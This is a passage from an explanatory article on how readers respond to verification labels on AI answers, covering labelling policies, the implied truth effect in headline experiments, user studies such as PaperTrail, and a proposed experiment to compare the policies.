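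When a later calculation uses an unchecked claim, the result also has to be labeled as depending on that claim. Suppose the agent adds that paying in advance would save $206. The addition program could be extended to confirm that 5% of $4,120 is $206, and the new claim would pass. But the saving exists only if the supplier offers the 5% discount, which is unchecked, so the "not covered" field has to list the discount here too.

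## How readers respond to verification labels

A verification label can prevent a mistake only if readers notice it, understand it and act on it. The table applies three labelling policies to the answer about the supplier, where a program had checked only the addition.

| Policy | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Mark every unchecked claim | The three orders come to $4,120. The supplier takes 5% off for payment in advance (not checked). A language model rated the supplier's risk of bankruptcy as low (not checked). |
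| Mark only checked claims | The three orders come to $4,120 (sum checked). The supplier takes 5% off for payment in advance. A language model rated the supplier's risk of bankruptcy as low. |
| Withhold unchecked claims | The three orders come to $4,120. |

### Benefits and costs of each policy

Marking every unchecked claim warns readers where they need to be careful and leaves the claim visible to anyone willing to check it. This works best when few claims are unchecked, because readers may start to ignore warnings if nearly every sentence has one. Warnings can also make people too cautious. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance on a model but made people more likely to reject its correct answers. Marking unchecked claims also depends on software that finds every claim, because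 a claim it misses has no warning and looks as if it passed a check.

Marking only checked claims avoids that problem, since an overlooked claim gets no mark. However, readers who don't know the rule may take the absence of a warning as approval. The mark can also replace the reader's own judgement. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examined AI study materials that experts had checked for a university course. Students' accounts suggest that they used the "verified" label as a shortcut instead of checking systematically. They trusted it because they knew the person who had done the checking. The study warns that such a label can stay in use after the checking has become cursory, for example when AI material grows faster than the time available to check it.

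Withholding unchecked claims requires nothing from readers, since they can't act on a claim they never see. The interwhen system withholds whole answers when it prints "No solution". But withholding also removes useful answers. In the tests of NabaOS, the tool-receipt system, 71.2% of responses with no support from a tool were correct, so withholding 100 of them would remove about 71 right answers and 29 wrong ones. If readers act on whatever they see, withholding is worthwhile only when a wrong answer does more than about 2.5 times (0.712 / 0.288) as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true of a drug dose but not of a restaurant suggestion.

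### The implied truth effect

Research on news provides the clearest evidence that readers take a missing warning as approval. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings more believable.

This can be a reasonable inference. Let p be the share of headlines that a reader expects to be true, and c the share that the reader thinks fact-checkers have examined. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, fact-checkers make no mistakes and label only false headlines. The probability that a headline without a warning is true is then

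p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

With p = 0.5 and c = 0.75, this is 0.8. Headlines without warnings are more likely to be true, but unchecked false ones gain credibility too. If fact-checkers also label the true headlines they examine, a missing label means only that nobody has checked the headline, and the probability returns to 0.5.

In the first experiment, from 2017, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw no warnings, and the others saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. It also raised the average rating of headlines that didn't carry it, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This increase, called the implied truth effect, was about a third as large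 as the effect of the warning itself. Both effects were small, possibly because many participants didn't notice the warnings.

The second experiment, from 2019, used a much more visible red "FALSE" stamp. The 1,568 participants, all social media users willing to share political content, each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw no stamps. Another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines, and a third saw those stamps plus "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones. The table shows the proportion of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

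| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed the implied truth effect. In the group with only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% of participants thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check. In the group with both stamps, 16.0% thought so, although they had been told that unstamped headlines were unchecked.

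Warnings can do more harm than good if they cover too few false claims. In the second experiment, a "FALSE" stamp reduced sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while the absence of a stamp increased it by 6.4 percentage points. At those rates, warnings reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than 6.4 / (6.4 + 13.7) ≈ 32% of them. The threshold would be lower if readers assumed that most headlines were unchecked.

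The reasoning behind the effect applies to AI answers too, because readers may not know whether an unmarked claim passed a check or never had one. The size of the effect may be quite different, because "Not checked" is a weaker warning than "FALSE". Headlines also come from many publishers, whereas one model writes all the claims in an answer, so a warning on one claim might lower trust in the others instead of raising it. Neither experiment had a group that saw only "TRUE" stamps, so they don't show how readers respond when only checked claims have a mark.

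### Tests with AI output

A similar effect occurs with labels on AI-generated images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that these labels made people more likely to believe misleading posts without a label and less likely to believe accurate posts with one. The labels only indicate how an image was made, but readers used them to judge whether a post was true.

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), an online experiment with 148 people, is the closest test of the three policies for text. Based on estimates of how factual each part of an answer was, the experiment either highlighted the less factual parts, highlighted the more factual parts, removed the less factual parts or made them vague. Removing the less factual parts or making them vague led to higher trust than highlighting did, and participants rated the answers just as highly. This is the best evidence for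 withholding, but if the estimates are wrong, readers will place more trust in an answer that still contains errors.

People also seem to like answers in which every part is marked. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred and trusted a design that colour-coded every phrase by its factuality score, and found the answer easier to validate than one without colours. In an earlier version of this work, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had first thought the answer accurate lost trust when they saw the scores, while more sceptical people gained it. Some of this change may be statistical, since people who give an extreme first rating tend to give a more moderate second one.

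Results for accuracy are less encouraging. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested uncertainty marks on AI answers to difficult medical questions. Participants were right 65.7% of the time without marks and between 61.7% and 64.8% with three kinds of marks, but the differences were not statistically significant. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether a model's answers were right. Highlights that linked the model's reasoning to facts in the question helped them recognise right answers but also led them to accept more wrong ones.

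In the largest of these experiments, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with a confidence rating, information about sources or neither. These indicators slightly changed how people viewed the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In separate interviews, participants disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that came from the source. One participant thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

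Evidence has helped people check AI answers more than model-written explanations have. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers against a document. They worked faster with either retrieved passages or model-written explanations than with the full document alone, but the explanations made them rely more on the answers and miss more errors. The study recommends passages for simple checks and the full document for more complex ones. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that web search results helped people detect a model's false statements but lowered their opinion of the system. A company that judges its product by user ratings might therefore remove a feature that helps users find errors.

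### PaperTrail

Even when labels reduce trust, people may not change what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 26 NASA researchers. Its system, also called PaperTrail, breaks a chatbot's answer and the papers it draws on into separate claims, then matches the two sets. Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim and evidence from a paper. Relevant claims from the papers appear on teal cards if the answer included them and on red cards if it left them out. A bar shows how many of these claims the answer covered, and the system flags unsupported claims.

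Every participant in the study used both PaperTrail and a comparison system, in random order. The comparison system worked like an ordinary chatbot with citations, where clicking a highlighted sentence showed the source text. Participants edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one summarising four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers against possible criticism. They had about 20 minutes for each and could question the chatbot as they worked.

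Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how much of the draft people kept:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced) / (words in the longer version).

The formula excludes common words such as "the". If a draft has 200 other words and a participant replaces 50 of them, reliance is 0.75. The other measures in the table are questionnaire scores.

| Measure | Citations | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
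|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |

PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the model, but they kept about as much of its draft as they did with ordinary citations. Participants who trusted the model more also kept more of its text when they saw ordinary citations (a correlation of 0.57), but this correlation was close to zero with PaperTrail (0.06).

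Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three explanations. Learning a complicated interface may have left less time for editing. Participants may have trusted PaperTrail to alert them to problems even as they trusted the model less. Or the display may have increased some people's trust and reduced others', so the changes cancelled out in the average. Participants' comments mostly support the first explanation. More than half mentioned a lack of time, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

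Another possible reason is that PaperTrail annotated the chatbot's answers but not the separate draft that participants were editing. To use a warning, they had to notice a problem in an answer and then find the same problem in the draft. Annotating the draft itself might have had more effect.

The reliance score also doesn't measure whether the edits improved the draft. Someone who removes the only false sentence gets almost the same score as someone who changes nothing, and nobody assessed the accuracy of the final texts. The labels could be wrong too, because a language model extracted and matched the claims. A flag could mean that the answer was wrong or that the system had missed the supporting passage.

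All 26 participants in the PaperTrail study worked for one organisation, 20 were men, and they used the system only once, with papers they didn't know well. Another 12 people finished the study, but the researchers excluded them for rushing, entering gibberish or reporting that delays had stopped them from engaging with the system. Excluding the people who reported delays may have made PaperTrail look more usable than it was. With so few participants, the study could also have missed a moderate change in editing.

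### Links and checking habits

An answer can sound well supported without giving readers anything to check. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) separated wording that suggests evidence from links that readers can open. For example, "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" suggests evidence, but readers need a link to the notice to inspect it.

One analysis covered about 369,000 chatbot answers from conversations in 2025 and earlier. Each answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and received a relevant reply from the user. Wording detected as an appeal to research, experts or another authority appeared in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained a written web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. In a small manual check, only 67% of the detected wording was actually an appeal to authority, which would reduce the ratio to about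 16 to 1. Some links may also be missing from the saved records. The difference is still large enough that a label such as "sourced" should require a source readers can open.

Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. The rest continued without visible objection, although some may have checked the answer elsewhere. Appeals to authority were more common before questions and objections than before acceptance, so these records do not suggest that such wording stopped people from asking questions.

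A link helps readers check a claim only if they open it. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Participants trusted citations for factual claims regardless of which website they pointed to, and usually felt no need to open them. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and received a link that seemed to come from a British health service trust. When the interviewer prompted the participant to open it, the page was about a training course called "Sage and Thyme" for talking to people in distress.

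Seymour and colleagues also reviewed Copilot's answers and found that spurious footnotes looked as plausible as errors in the main text. A model that invents or misreads a fact can also invent or misread its source, so a citation that comes only from the model is another unchecked claim. The 20 participants came from one university, and 17 were women. The study didn't measure how often the footnotes were wrong.

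People report checking more often than these observations suggest. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. Some who said they checked everything also admitted relying uncritically on AI summaries. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the surveys reached different groups, and the 2025 survey recruited partly through the researchers' own university.

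### Choosing and testing a policy

The evidence supports visibly labelling both checked and unchecked claims. The headline experiments show that marking only one kind is risky, and participants liked seeing a mark on every phrase. A label should also link to the evidence, because passages and search results helped people find errors more reliably than confidence marks did. There is little evidence that labels alone improve decisions. If acting on a wrong claim could cause serious harm, it is safer for the software to withhold the claim or block the action than to rely on a warning.

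To compare the policies directly, researchers would give every group the same AI answers and the same verdicts from an external checker. They would randomly assign participants to one of five versions: no labels, marks on unchecked claims, marks on checked claims, marks on both, or unchecked claims withheld. The answers would include true and false unchecked claims, along with a few that the labelling software had missed. Participants would make a decision with a known right answer, such as how much to pay a supplier, and could open the sources or decline to decide.

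The study would mainly measure how many false claims people accepted, how many true claims they rejected, how often they declined to decide and how long they took. Varying the share of unchecked claims from 10% to 80%, over several weeks, would show when people begin to ignore warnings. Each group would need about 850 independent judgements to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the rise from 29.8% to 36.2% in the second headline experiment. Judgements from the same person aren't fully independent, so the actual number would have to be higher.
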